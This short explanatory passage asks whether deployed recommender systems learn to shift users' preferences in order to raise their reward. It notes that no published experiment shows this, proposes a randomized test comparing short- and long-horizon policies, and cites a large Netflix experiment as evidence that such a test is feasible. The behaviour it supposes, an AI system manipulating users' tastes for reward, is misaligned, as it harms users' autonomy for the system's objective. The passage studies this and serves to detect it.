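No published experiment, including those from 2025 and 2026, shows that a deployed recommender learned to change its users' preferences because doing so increased its reward. This absence is weak evidence of safety, since outsiders can't run the necessary test and companies have little reason to publish an unfavourable result.

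A company could test for this incentive by training two policies that differ only in their horizon and randomly assigning users to them for several months. It would then show both groups the same recommendations for a while and ask what they wanted to see. If the long-horizon group's tastes had moved further towards whatever earned the most reward, the incentive would be the most likely explanation.

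For *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), Netflix spent five weeks randomly promoting different categories, such as films or series, to eight groups of about a million users each. This changed what people saw about as much as the company's routine experiments do, so an experiment of this scale is manageable.
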